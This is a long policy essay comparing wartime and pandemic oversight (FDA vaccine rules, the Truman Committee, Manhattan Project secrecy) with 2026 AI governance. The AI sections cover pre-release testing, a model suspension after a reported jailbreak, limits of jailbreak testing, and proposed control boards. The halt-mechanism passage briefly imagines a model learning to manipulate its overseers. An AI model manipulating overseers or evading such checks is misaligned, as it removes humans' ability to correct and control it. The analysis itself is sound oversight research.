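A vaccine could reach 50% efficacy by luck in a small trial, so the FDA also wanted the lower end of the statistical range to be above 30%. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and 25 vaccinated people and 50 people on the placebo fall ill. The estimate is 50%, but the 95% range runs from about 19% to 69%, so the vaccine fails. If 60 and 120 people fall ill instead, the estimate is still 50%, but the vaccine passes because the range starts at about 32%.

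The FDA also refused to accept antibody levels in the blood, or any other substitute for counting illnesses, as evidence that a vaccine worked. According to Morrison Foerster's *FDA Establishes Clear Requirements for COVID-19 Vaccine*, the agency held that no such measure could yet reasonably predict whether a vaccine would protect people. This ruled out the fastest way to reach a decision, since antibodies appear within weeks and a company can measure them in a few hundred volunteers.

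Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* reported that the FDA appeared to set a precedent by naming a figure for approval. On the day the agency published the figure, its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, promised a Senate committee that the FDA would maintain its standards (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine guidance, setting 50% effectiveness threshold*). Because the threshold was a number, anyone who could read a trial report could check whether the agency had kept that promise.

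### Two months

The White House accepted the 50% rule without a public fight, but it resisted the FDA's September proposal to withhold emergency authorization from a vaccine until half of the people in its trial had been followed for at least two months after their last dose. Most serious side effects of earlier vaccines had appeared within about six weeks. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and it was still enrolling people in September, so the rule left no time for an authorization before the election.

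On 23 September Trump said that the proposal sounded like "a political move" and that the White House might not approve it. White House officials then had the guidance for about two weeks without clearing it. But the FDA had called a public meeting of its outside vaccine advisers for 22 October and had to give them a briefing paper. In that paper, FDA (2020) promised "as much transparency as possible to the American public" and set out the two-month standard. After the agency posted the paper on 6 October, the White House could no longer keep the standard secret by blocking the guidance, and it cleared the guidance the same day. Trump called the guidance a "political hit job" on Twitter.

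The trials then beat the 50% figure easily.

| | Pfizer | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| People who received an injection or were assigned one | 43,448 | 30,420 |
| Cases in the vaccinated group | 8 | 11 |
| Cases in the placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy | 95% | 94.1% |
| Advisers' vote | 17 to 4, one abstention | 20 to 0, one abstention |
| Emergency authorization | 11 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 |

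The two-month rule is a safeguard that survived, and the delay it caused is unusually easy to estimate. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November, reached the two-month mark about a week later and applied on 20 November. The rule therefore delayed the application by at most 11 days, unless Pfizer would have looked at its data sooner without the rule. The company had planned a first look after only 32 cases, but dropped the idea after talking to the FDA.

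The pressure continued until 11 December, when the White House chief of staff reportedly told Hahn to authorize Pfizer's vaccine that day or resign. Hahn disputed that account. The agency authorized the vaccine that evening. By then the trial had ended and the advisers had voted, so a threat could have sped up the authorization by a few hours at most.

### Pauses

AstraZeneca stopped its trials around the world on 6 September 2020, after a British volunteer developed a serious inflammation of the spinal cord. Britain let its trial restart within a week. The FDA kept the American trial on hold for 47 days, until 23 October, and the vaccine never received US authorization. In March 2021, the independent board that monitored the American trial publicly objected that the company had announced an efficacy of 79% based on outdated data. Two days later, AstraZeneca corrected the figure to 76%.

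On 13 April 2021, after about 6.8 million people had received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use. Six women had developed a rare kind of blood clot in the brain together with a low platelet count, and one had died. The known rate was below one in a million. The CDC's outside advisers met in public the next day and asked for more data. On 23 April, with 15 cases known, they voted 10 to 4 to resume use, and the agencies lifted the pause with a warning for younger women.

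The trial vaccinated about 22,000 people, too few to measure such a small risk. One of them had a clot in the brain, which led Johnson & Johnson to pause the trial for 11 days in October 2020, but investigators found no clear evidence that the vaccine caused the clot. Even a good trial left a danger that only monitoring after release could establish.

The factory rules also had some effect. The contractor Emergent BioSolutions made ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at a plant in Baltimore, and contaminated a batch of one with the other, spoiling up to 15 million doses. None reached the public, because Johnson & Johnson's own checks caught the mistake and the FDA had not yet cleared the plant. Emergent stopped production at the agency's request on 16 April 2021 and could not restart until 29 July, 104 days later. In June the FDA ruled that about 60 million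 more doses were unusable.

Officials had known about weaknesses at Emergent's plant since the spring of 2020 and had relied on it anyway, much as the Army relied on the engine plant at Lockland. Unlike the Lockland plant, Emergent could not ship anything until an agency outside the production effort approved it.

Each of these halts did the country fairly little harm because the government had backed several vaccines. Most Americans vaccinated by April 2021 had received Pfizer's or Moderna's, and those injections continued during the halts. A regulator with only one vaccine would have found it much harder to pause its use over six cases in nearly seven million doses.

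### The malaria drug

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that slowed the virus in laboratory dishes. In March 2020 a French team reported good results from a study of 36 patients who had not been randomly assigned to treatment. Trump said on 19 March that the drug could be a "game changer". Nine days later the FDA authorized the use of hydroxychloroquine and a related drug, chloroquine, from the national stockpile for some hospital patients. Rick Bright, the official who had formally requested the authorization, later complained that his superiors had wanted even wider access.

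The law allowed it, because an emergency authorization only requires the FDA to find that a product "may be effective" and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. Hospitals were filling up and no treatment was available, so many doctors considered a small chance of benefit from a familiar drug acceptable.

A large British trial called RECOVERY settled the question on 5 June. Among patients given hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those given only the usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the results made a useful benefit very unlikely. The FDA withdrew the authorization on 15 June.

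### Why one check held and the other gave way

The same law governed both decisions, so the legal standard can't explain the difference. The FDA chose to hold the vaccines to a higher standard than the law's "may be effective." Hundreds of millions of healthy people would take them, so the acceptable risk was lower than for a treatment given to someone who is already dying. That was a good reason for the higher standard, but it could not by itself stop a president from overriding it.

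The FDA may have held firm on vaccines partly because it had learned from its mistake with hydroxychloroquine, but the timing suggests that this isn't the full explanation. On 23 August, more than two months after the hydroxychloroquine reversal and six weeks before it held firm on vaccines, the agency authorized blood plasma from recovered patients, again without a proper randomized trial. Hahn stood beside the president and greatly overstated how many lives the plasma would save, then admitted the error the next day.

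The vaccine process had protections that neither treatment had. The FDA had published the evidence it wanted to see and had promised that outside scientists would discuss each vaccine in public before it made a decision. Peter Marks, the head of its vaccine division, had said he would resign if the agency approved a vaccine that had not been shown to work. If the White House had overruled the agency, it would have had to do so publicly, and people would have known which standard it was setting aside.

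The companies also helped. On 8 September the heads of nine vaccine makers pledged to apply for authorization only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. They acted partly out of self-interest, since a company would have gained little from being early with a vaccine that people refused. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72% in May to 51% in September. The companies that donated hydroxychloroquine had no new product to protect, since doctors had prescribed the drug for decades.

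These protections all arrived within a few months of one another and favored the same outcome, so one case can't show which was essential. The direct evidence is strongest for the public meeting of advisers, because the dates show that the FDA used it to get around the White House.

### Was the review still too slow?

Roughly 40,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in the 21 days between Pfizer's application and the FDA's authorization of its vaccine. The agency's advisers did not meet until almost three weeks after the application. Critics such as the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that the FDA should have moved much faster, and Britain authorized the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA.

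An earlier decision could have saved only a fraction of those 40,000 people, because there were very few doses. Pfizer's first shipment was about 2.9 million, and a faster review would not have sped up production of the rest. The largest gain would have been in nursing homes, where about 5,000 residents a week were dying. Protecting every resident three weeks earlier would have saved some 15,000 lives. This is an upper limit, because vaccination teams took weeks to visit every home and the vaccine takes time to work.

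Defenders of the review usually reply that its visible, unhurried pace persuaded more people to accept the vaccine. KFF, a health research group, later estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 of the adult COVID deaths between June 2021 and March 2022. Perhaps 80 million adults were not fully vaccinated at a typical moment in that period, so there was about one preventable death for every 340 of them. One percent of American adults is about 2.6 million people, so vaccinating another 1% might have saved around 7,500 lives. To make up for the most deaths the wait could plausibly have caused, the review would have had to win over about two adults in a hundred. In Pew's polls, willingness to get the vaccine rose to 60% by November, but the excellent trial results also came out that month, and nobody can say how much of the rise came from trust in the FDA.

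A more ambitious criticism is that researchers could have vaccinated volunteers and then deliberately infected them, which might have shown within weeks whether the vaccines worked. Thousands of people offered to take part. But Britain, which went furthest with the idea, did not infect its first volunteers until March 2021, because scientists had to prepare the virus and find a safe dose. Critics can fairly answer that officials might have started those preparations a year earlier. A study of a few dozen healthy young adults would still have provided little evidence about safety in older people, so it could have replaced only part of the large trials.

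### Government testing of AI before release

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the department had also renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests the models and can keep testing them after release. The agreements give the center access to the models but no power to block their release. Some officials wanted the same arrangement when the White House considered a formal review of new models that month, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

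Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), followed the same approach. It told agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA director then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

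Thirty days is longer than the 21 the FDA spent on Pfizer's application. But the FDA was reviewing a trial that had already run for almost four months, while the government's AI testers have to produce much of their own evidence within the window. The FDA also asked for at least two months, whereas the order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a developer could give the testers only two days and still comply.

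The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or there was too little time. The order also focuses on hacking, so a model that was poor at breaking into computers but good at designing pathogens might never qualify for review.

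### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that ruled out new licensing powers, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for everyone to comply. Public access to Fable returned on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that the controls had been relaxed.

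The cause seems to have been a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reportedly found. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the treasury secretary, and the order followed a 24-hour scramble. Anthropic answered that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken seriously enough a request to fix the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders can't tell who was right, because the government has not published its evidence.

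The legal basis was also weak. The department used export law, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it abroad. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the numbers that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which the department had treated as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers. The essay finds the directive's legal support "novel and uncertain". An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June.

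The episode is quite similar to the Johnson & Johnson pause in length and scale. In both cases, a fault found after release led to the removal of a product that millions of people were using.

| | Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 days | 18 days for Fable |
| Evidence given to the public | Six cases, with ages, symptoms and doses given | None from the government |
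| Outside advisers | Two public meetings | None |
| Legal basis | Established powers over medicines | Disputed use of export law |
| Reason for ending it | Published estimate of benefits and risks | Not set out in a comparable review |

The Fable order, like an FDA decision, could stop a release at once, at great cost to the company. But like the hydroxychloroquine authorization, it was issued without a published standard or a public meeting. The use of such a power is hard to forecast because it depends on what a few officials believe that week. They could waive it for a favoured company as easily as they used it against Anthropic.

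The government has continued to rely on requests, which a company that depends on its goodwill may treat as orders. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. In August the White House completed the testing framework that the June order had called for, which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as voluntary. The text was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement "de facto" licensing. Later reports that officials have rejected or delayed several unreleased models are consistent with that description.

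### Proposals for a real regulator

As of early December 2026, no federal law gives an agency a general power to block the release of an AI model. A House bill introduced in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). That month the administration was considering an independent body, based on the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA, that would vet models with the industry's help (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, prefers approval by something like the FDA (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

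Anthropic also says that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and open process set out in law. Its support resembles the vaccine makers' pledge, but there is less commercial pressure behind it. In 2020 people could refuse a vaccine they distrusted, and half were inclined to. AI companies have enough customers, regardless of how much trust people express in polls.

Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with its own emergency powers. He expects critics to object that the industry would capture it, and replies that in the June shutdown, one company's unverified claim already determined what happened to another's product. This is a fair point about June, but it doesn't show that a permanent agency would resist pressure any better. In 2020, the FDA resisted pressure in some cases and yielded in others.

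Illinois has gone further than the federal government on outside checks. A law signed in July 2026 will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. An auditor can establish whether a company kept its promises and recorded its tests honestly, but needs an outside standard to judge whether the promises were adequate. A mobilization that began in 2027 could be well under way before the first audit.

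### Testing without an endpoint

In a vaccine trial, researchers count one outcome, confirmed illness, and compare how often it occurs in people who got the vaccine and people who got a placebo. AI testing has no agreed equivalent. The worst harms have not happened, so nobody can count them, and nobody can compare the world with a version in which the model doesn't exist. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, says there is "no common measuring stick" for deciding when a model becomes dangerous. It proposes that the government publish a hazard scale within six months, similar to those for nuclear plants and laboratories that handle germs, and place independent examiners inside the companies.

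Today's AI tests are closer to measuring antibodies than to counting illness. A high score on a hacking test suggests that a model could help a criminal, but the added damage would depend on the model's safeguards, the criminal's skill and the victims' defences. The FDA rejected antibody levels as evidence that a vaccine worked because it did not know how well they predicted protection. An AI regulator that applied the same rule would have almost no evidence by which to judge a model.

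Publishing the test is also riskier for AI than for vaccines, because a company can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer. Published details of a hacking test might help attackers as well. These are reasonable grounds for keeping some of the NSA's methods classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The FDA did both too, but outside scientists could question it in public. The federation proposes that the standards be checked by research centres that already do secret work for the Defense Department. This would provide some of that scrutiny without publishing the test.

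A lot of risk can also remain when a test finds no problems. If n independent attempts to defeat a model's safeguards all fail, testers can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n. A thousand failures are consistent with a success rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 successes in a million attempts. Before launch, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government, spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Nobody found a method that worked broadly, but Anthropic still expected someone eventually would.

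But the rule that the White House fought over in 2020 set a minimum observation time, not an efficacy figure. Reviewers had to watch for two months before they decided, and officials could set that standard without knowing which side effects might appear. An AI regulator could publish similar minimums today, such as a number of days of outside testing or hours of attempted jailbreaks. Meeting them would not prove a model safe, but publishing them would make it easier for the public to notice if a president in a hurry asked the testers to skip them.

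Such a rule would need to start earlier than a vaccine rule does, because a company can use a new model in its own research long before customers see it. The 30 days in Trump's order begin only when a company is preparing to give outsiders access. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is sceptical of most new regulation, yet finds it more practical to require an evaluation before a model helps to develop its successor than to ban self-improving AI outright. Lorica then asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough, both of which the FDA did for vaccines.

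## Secrecy, outside oversight and the end of emergency powers

During the Second World War, a Senate committee under Harry Truman publicly investigated camps, ships and aircraft engines and published its findings. But only a handful of members of Congress knew they were funding the atomic bomb, which cost about as much as all American radar. The programs Truman investigated and the bomb had the same president and war secretary, so we can learn more about secrecy from comparing them than from most historical comparisons.

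### A committee with $15,000

Harry Truman, then a little-known senator from Missouri, drove 10,000 miles around military sites. At one site, he saw building materials spoiling in the snow while hundreds of men stood around collecting pay, according to the Levin Center's *Harry Truman and the Investigation of Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in WWII*. He proposed a committee in February 1941, and the Senate agreed unanimously on 1 March. Its seven members could summon witnesses and documents, hold hearings and publish reports, but they could not cancel contracts.

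The committee's first budget was $15,000, at a time when Congress had recently voted $10.5 billion for defence. Congressional leaders assured Roosevelt that the committee could not cause much trouble with so little money, according to *The Truman Committee*, an older Senate web page. By the autumn it had $50,000 and a staff of lawyers and accountants under a former federal prosecutor, HistoryNet reports.

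The committee began with Army camps, which it found usually ran over budget. The contract for Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri included 17 miles of railway to bring in supplies, but the line could not be finished in time, so trucks carried everything. The Army then changed how it awarded contracts. When the United States entered the war in December 1941, critics in the White House and Congress wanted to close the committee, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. The reputation it had earned in its first nine months probably helped it survive. Over seven years it held 432 public hearings and about 300 closed ones, and issued 51 unanimous reports, for less than $1 million.

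The usual estimate of the committee's savings, $10 billion to $15 billion, is much less reliable than those counts. The Levin Center reports it only as something people believe, Time attributes the upper figure to "some reports", and the older Senate page puts the savings in the millions. The only large sum the Levin Center ties to a particular recommendation is $250 million, from letting the Army's engineers manage military housing projects, which is at most 2.5% of the total. Any estimate also depends on how much waste would have continued without the committee, which nobody can observe. But even $250 million is more than 250 times what the committee cost.

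The committee's oversight also had gaps. Critics accused it of avoiding complaints that military contractors discriminated against Black workers. It cleared a fellow Democratic senator who had accepted a war contractor's gift of a swimming pool built with scarce steel and brass.

### Who knew about the bomb

At first the War Department paid for the bomb with money that Congress had voted for other purposes, but by early 1944 it needed new funds. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, went with Vannevar Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to tell three House leaders about the project. Four senators learned of it in June. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) names all seven, who made up little more than 1% of Congress. They were told two years after Roosevelt had tentatively approved the project.

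The 1944 request was for $800 million, under the heading "expediting production". Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* is an interview with Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who traced the money. She found that one senator got a phone call an hour before his briefing and was told not to tell even his staff. The leaders agreed to tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question certain items. Edmondson read the floor debates and found no real discussion of the bill's contents.

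The seven leaders could legally have refused the money, but they had only one meeting to judge a weapon based on physics that was new to them, and they had no experts of their own. Senator Elmer Thomas had never heard of fission. A leader who refused could not have told his colleagues why. By General Groves's account, the House leaders approved without reservation. Pry stresses that the project could not have gone ahead without the seven, which fairly corrects histories that leave Congress out. But finding the money discreetly did not amount to checking how the Army spent it.

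Members outside the circle could do even less. When Truman's committee decided to visit the Hanford site, the War Department refused. Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry until after the war, so Truman learned what the plant made only when he became president in April 1945. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes a closed hearing that February, where Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

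Representative Albert Engel was harder to satisfy. Patterson met him and two colleagues, assured them that capable people were in charge, and said he himself did not know the nature of the project. He then recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which would "satisfy him for the time being". Engel finally toured Oak Ridge after Roosevelt's death. Groves wrote that the visiting congressmen were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson advises caution with some of what Groves said.

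Secrecy kept information from Congress more effectively than it prevented spying or gossip. The project's security staff opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Secrecy achieved its main purpose, since Germany and Japan learned little, but the Soviet Union learned a great deal. Secrecy had also kept Oak Ridge's managers from knowing how dangerous their wet uranium was.

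### Dissent in the summer of 1945

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its members included Bush, his deputy James Conant, and James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. The physicists Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence advised the committee but were not members. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the committee also met executives of four industrial contractors. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning.

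Ten days later, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, signed a report against a surprise attack. They argued that dropping the bomb without first demonstrating it in an uninhabited place would make an arms race inevitable, and that only international control could then stop the race. The four physicists disagreed because they could not think of a technical demonstration that would persuade Japan to surrender. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information, the committee sided with them on 21 June. The Franck report therefore got an answer, but from men who had led the work, and after the committee had already made its recommendation.

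On 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. Szilard sent the petition through Compton, who passed it to the Army. Groves held it until 1 August and then sent it to Stimson's office. The order to drop the bomb had gone out a week earlier, and Truman was still abroad. There is no sign that he saw the petition before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

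A faster messenger might not have changed the decision. In a July poll of 150 Chicago scientists, only 13% opposed any military use of the bomb in the war, including 2% who wanted to keep it secret. Most of the 13% wanted a public demonstration instead. The most popular choice, with 46%, was a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, but people could interpret that phrase in very different ways. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, had full access to the secret and a right to be heard as a member of the Interim Committee. Within days of the committee's final decision, he was urging that Japan get a warning, but he didn't change the decision.

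Because of secrecy, the dissenters could not publish, and almost nobody in Congress was allowed to know what they were objecting to. That left an appeal to the president, which had to go through the officers whose plan they opposed.

### What ended and what stayed

| Case | What ended | What lasted or came back |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | MIT's radar laboratory closed on 31 December 1945, and the research office that funded it at the end of 1947 | Government research contracts with universities |
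| Aircraft | The War Production Board closed on 3 November 1945, and most wartime priority powers lapsed by 1947 | Priority powers returned in 1950, and Congress passed a lasting version of the wartime contract powers in 1958 |
| Manhattan Project | Army control ended at the start of 1947 | Nuclear secrecy, in law since August 1946 |
| Apollo | The last landing was in December 1972 | NASA's flexible contracting power and the safety panel created after the fire |
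| Operation Warp Speed | The two departments' partnership ended in December 2021, and the public health emergency in May 2023 | Protection from lawsuits, which the health secretary extended in 2024 to the end of 2029 |

Most of the special organizations closed quickly. The War Production Board lasted 80 days after Japan announced its surrender. Apollo had no emergency powers to give up, and it ended when Congress and the White House would no longer pay for more landings.

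Legal powers were harder to end. Congress revived the contract powers of the First War Powers Act for the Korean War, and in 1958 put them into a standing law that applies during any declared national emergency. At least one such emergency has been in force since 1979. The protection for vaccine makers could last eight years longer than Warp Speed.

Secrecy about radar ended early, and MIT's physicists published much of what they had learned in 28 volumes, but nuclear secrecy continued. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, 351 days after the surrender announcement. Scientists who could now speak in public had helped to defeat an earlier bill that would have given the military a larger role. The act transferred the plants to a civilian commission and required it to keep a joint committee of 18 members of Congress "fully and currently informed". This gave the committee a right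 to know that the seven wartime leaders never had, and it used that right partly to press for more weapons and reactors.

The same act made permanent the wartime rule that nuclear research is "born classified", which Pry credits to Groves. Information about how to make bombs or the material for them is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it until an official releases it. The rule remains in force 80 years later, and about a third of the project's official history was still classified in 2024, according to Statecraft. The Federation of American Scientists also traces later government secrecy practices, including hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress, to the project.

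Whether an emergency measure outlasts the crisis seems to depend on what happens when nobody acts. A laboratory closes if it gets no new money, but information stays secret until someone reviews it. The Defense Production Act falls in between, because it expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has nearly always done. If AI follows this pattern, a merged research team might break up within a few years of a crisis, while clearance rules like those the NSA proposed in 2026 could last for decades.

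The Truman Committee outlived its emergency as well. In 1948 the Senate turned it into a standing subcommittee on investigations, which still exists.

### Designing the checks first

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes ways to make a government-run AI project safer, without taking a position on whether there should be one. The central proposal is a civilian board of technical experts. Unlike the Interim Committee's four physicists, the board's members would have votes, and an act of Congress would make their decisions binding. The president would appoint them and the Senate would confirm them, as with the commissioners who regulate nuclear power.

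The project's engineers would have to come back to the board before training a large model, between the two main stages of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems. Each time, they would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. They could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board approved.

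Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run immediately. The order would go through one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt would have to justify it in writing to the project's safety monitors within about an hour. If the threat looked credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Toyota similarly lets assembly workers stop a production line. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power, which is why longer pauses would need more senior approval.

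For less urgent disagreements, a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a model. A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the complaint. A surrogate can argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous, and the employee can appeal. Szilard had no comparable procedure. Whistleblower law would also need to change. It protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but AI risks are often too uncertain to qualify.

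These rules would have helped with a hazard like the one at Oak Ridge. They would have done much less for Franck and Szilard, who objected to how the government planned to use the bomb, because the board would judge only technical safety and leave strategic questions to the government. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board this way to keep it from becoming too powerful. The limit is reasonable, but it leaves decisions about use to a few officials, as in 1945.

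Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. This creates a more immediate difficulty for the design, because a president who had started the project to beat China would have to accept a halt ordered by a board for lack of evidence that the models were safe. Congress can make the board's vote binding, but it could also repeal the law or appoint more agreeable members.

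### The case for tighter security

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, make the fullest argument for locking down AI development. The brothers run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the government, and interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including laboratory staff, special forces operators and former intelligence agency hackers. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. If so, a faster American project may just give China the results sooner, and the United States has no lead until its laboratories are secure.

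Harris and Harris's main practical point is that security takes years and can't be added at the end. China makes many of the components in American data centres, and some of these could hide surveillance or sabotage equipment. Trained models are kept in buildings that weren't designed to withstand a hostile state. Harris and Harris therefore want work to begin on a new, secure, gigawatt-scale data centre before anyone knows whether superintelligence is close.

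Readers can check only part of this. Public cases of Chinese hacking and theft support the general worry, but the claim about every company rests largely on anonymous interviews, and the authors blacked out some of the text. The claim could still be right, since people with such knowledge can rarely speak openly.

Security also conflicts with the need for power. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that the project should stay in one region because links between distant data centres would be too easy to attack, even over dedicated cables. But a project on the scale Berg and Ho described would need at least 18 gigawatts, which is far easier to find across many sites. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that such a project would use too much energy to hide, so the government could protect what was inside but, unlike Groves, could not hide the site's existence.

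They want oversight even when the work is secret. Several people would have to approve major decisions, as with nuclear weapons, and overseers would talk to researchers directly instead of hearing from company executives. They admit that such checks take time and let more people know the secrets. They also want the project to try to disrupt similar efforts by rivals, an aim that is harder to combine with restraint.

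### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the two premises behind a race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it a military advantage decisive enough to defeat even a nuclear power. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes both premises should be afraid to race.

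If China accepted the premises of the case for racing, it would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. It would hold back only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win. But the case for racing assumes that China does understand the stakes, and a project this large is unlikely to stay secret. If China thought it could win, the race would be too close for anyone to have time for safety. Successful Chinese espionage would leave the United States with little lead, and preventing it would give China more reason to attack.

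A country that survived this stage would still have to control what it built. A decisive advantage requires a jump so fast that rivals can't catch up, which leaves little time to adapt methods of control. Even if the country succeeded, whoever commanded a system that could defeat foreign armies could probably overpower domestic opponents too.

Many people think of such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then the better choice when:

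10q > 2q + (1 − q), or q > 1/9

So a country needs to be only about 11% confident in its rival, and inspections could be far from perfect. This result depends heavily on the 2, an invented number for the value of winning alone. If that value is W, the condition becomes q > 1/(11 − W). At W = 9 a country needs 50% confidence, and above 10 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. People who disagree about racing may be disagreeing about W, because those who expect to control the technology put a high value on getting it first.

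Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational even for a worried government. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building it below 10%.

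Verification now looks harder than it did in 2024. Some analysts then expected a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that satellites could tell apart from civilian ones, though they noted that training spread over many sites could change this. American companies already have about as many chips as such a project would need, and use them to serve customers. A government could reassign those chips without constructing new buildings, so inspectors would have to look inside the existing data centres. States often reject arms control because inspections close enough to prove compliance also expose other secrets.

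History only partly supports the prediction of an attack. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and did not strike the Soviet program, though it also underestimated how quickly that program was moving. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests a less direct path to war, in which an AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into fighting. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) develop the more hopeful argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

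### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, compares a merged project with several competing ones. Merging would end most of the racing between American companies, although regulation could reduce it too, and companies sometimes compete to look safer. Merging could either ease or intensify the race with China. If it gave the United States a larger lead, the country would have time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own efforts in response, and a government that had justified the project by the need to win would find it hard to stop.

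On computing power alone, the 2026 figures favour the merged project more than Forethought expected, because all of China's chips would fall far short of a pooled American project's. That advantage would last only if China could not steal the result. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but would be a far more valuable target.

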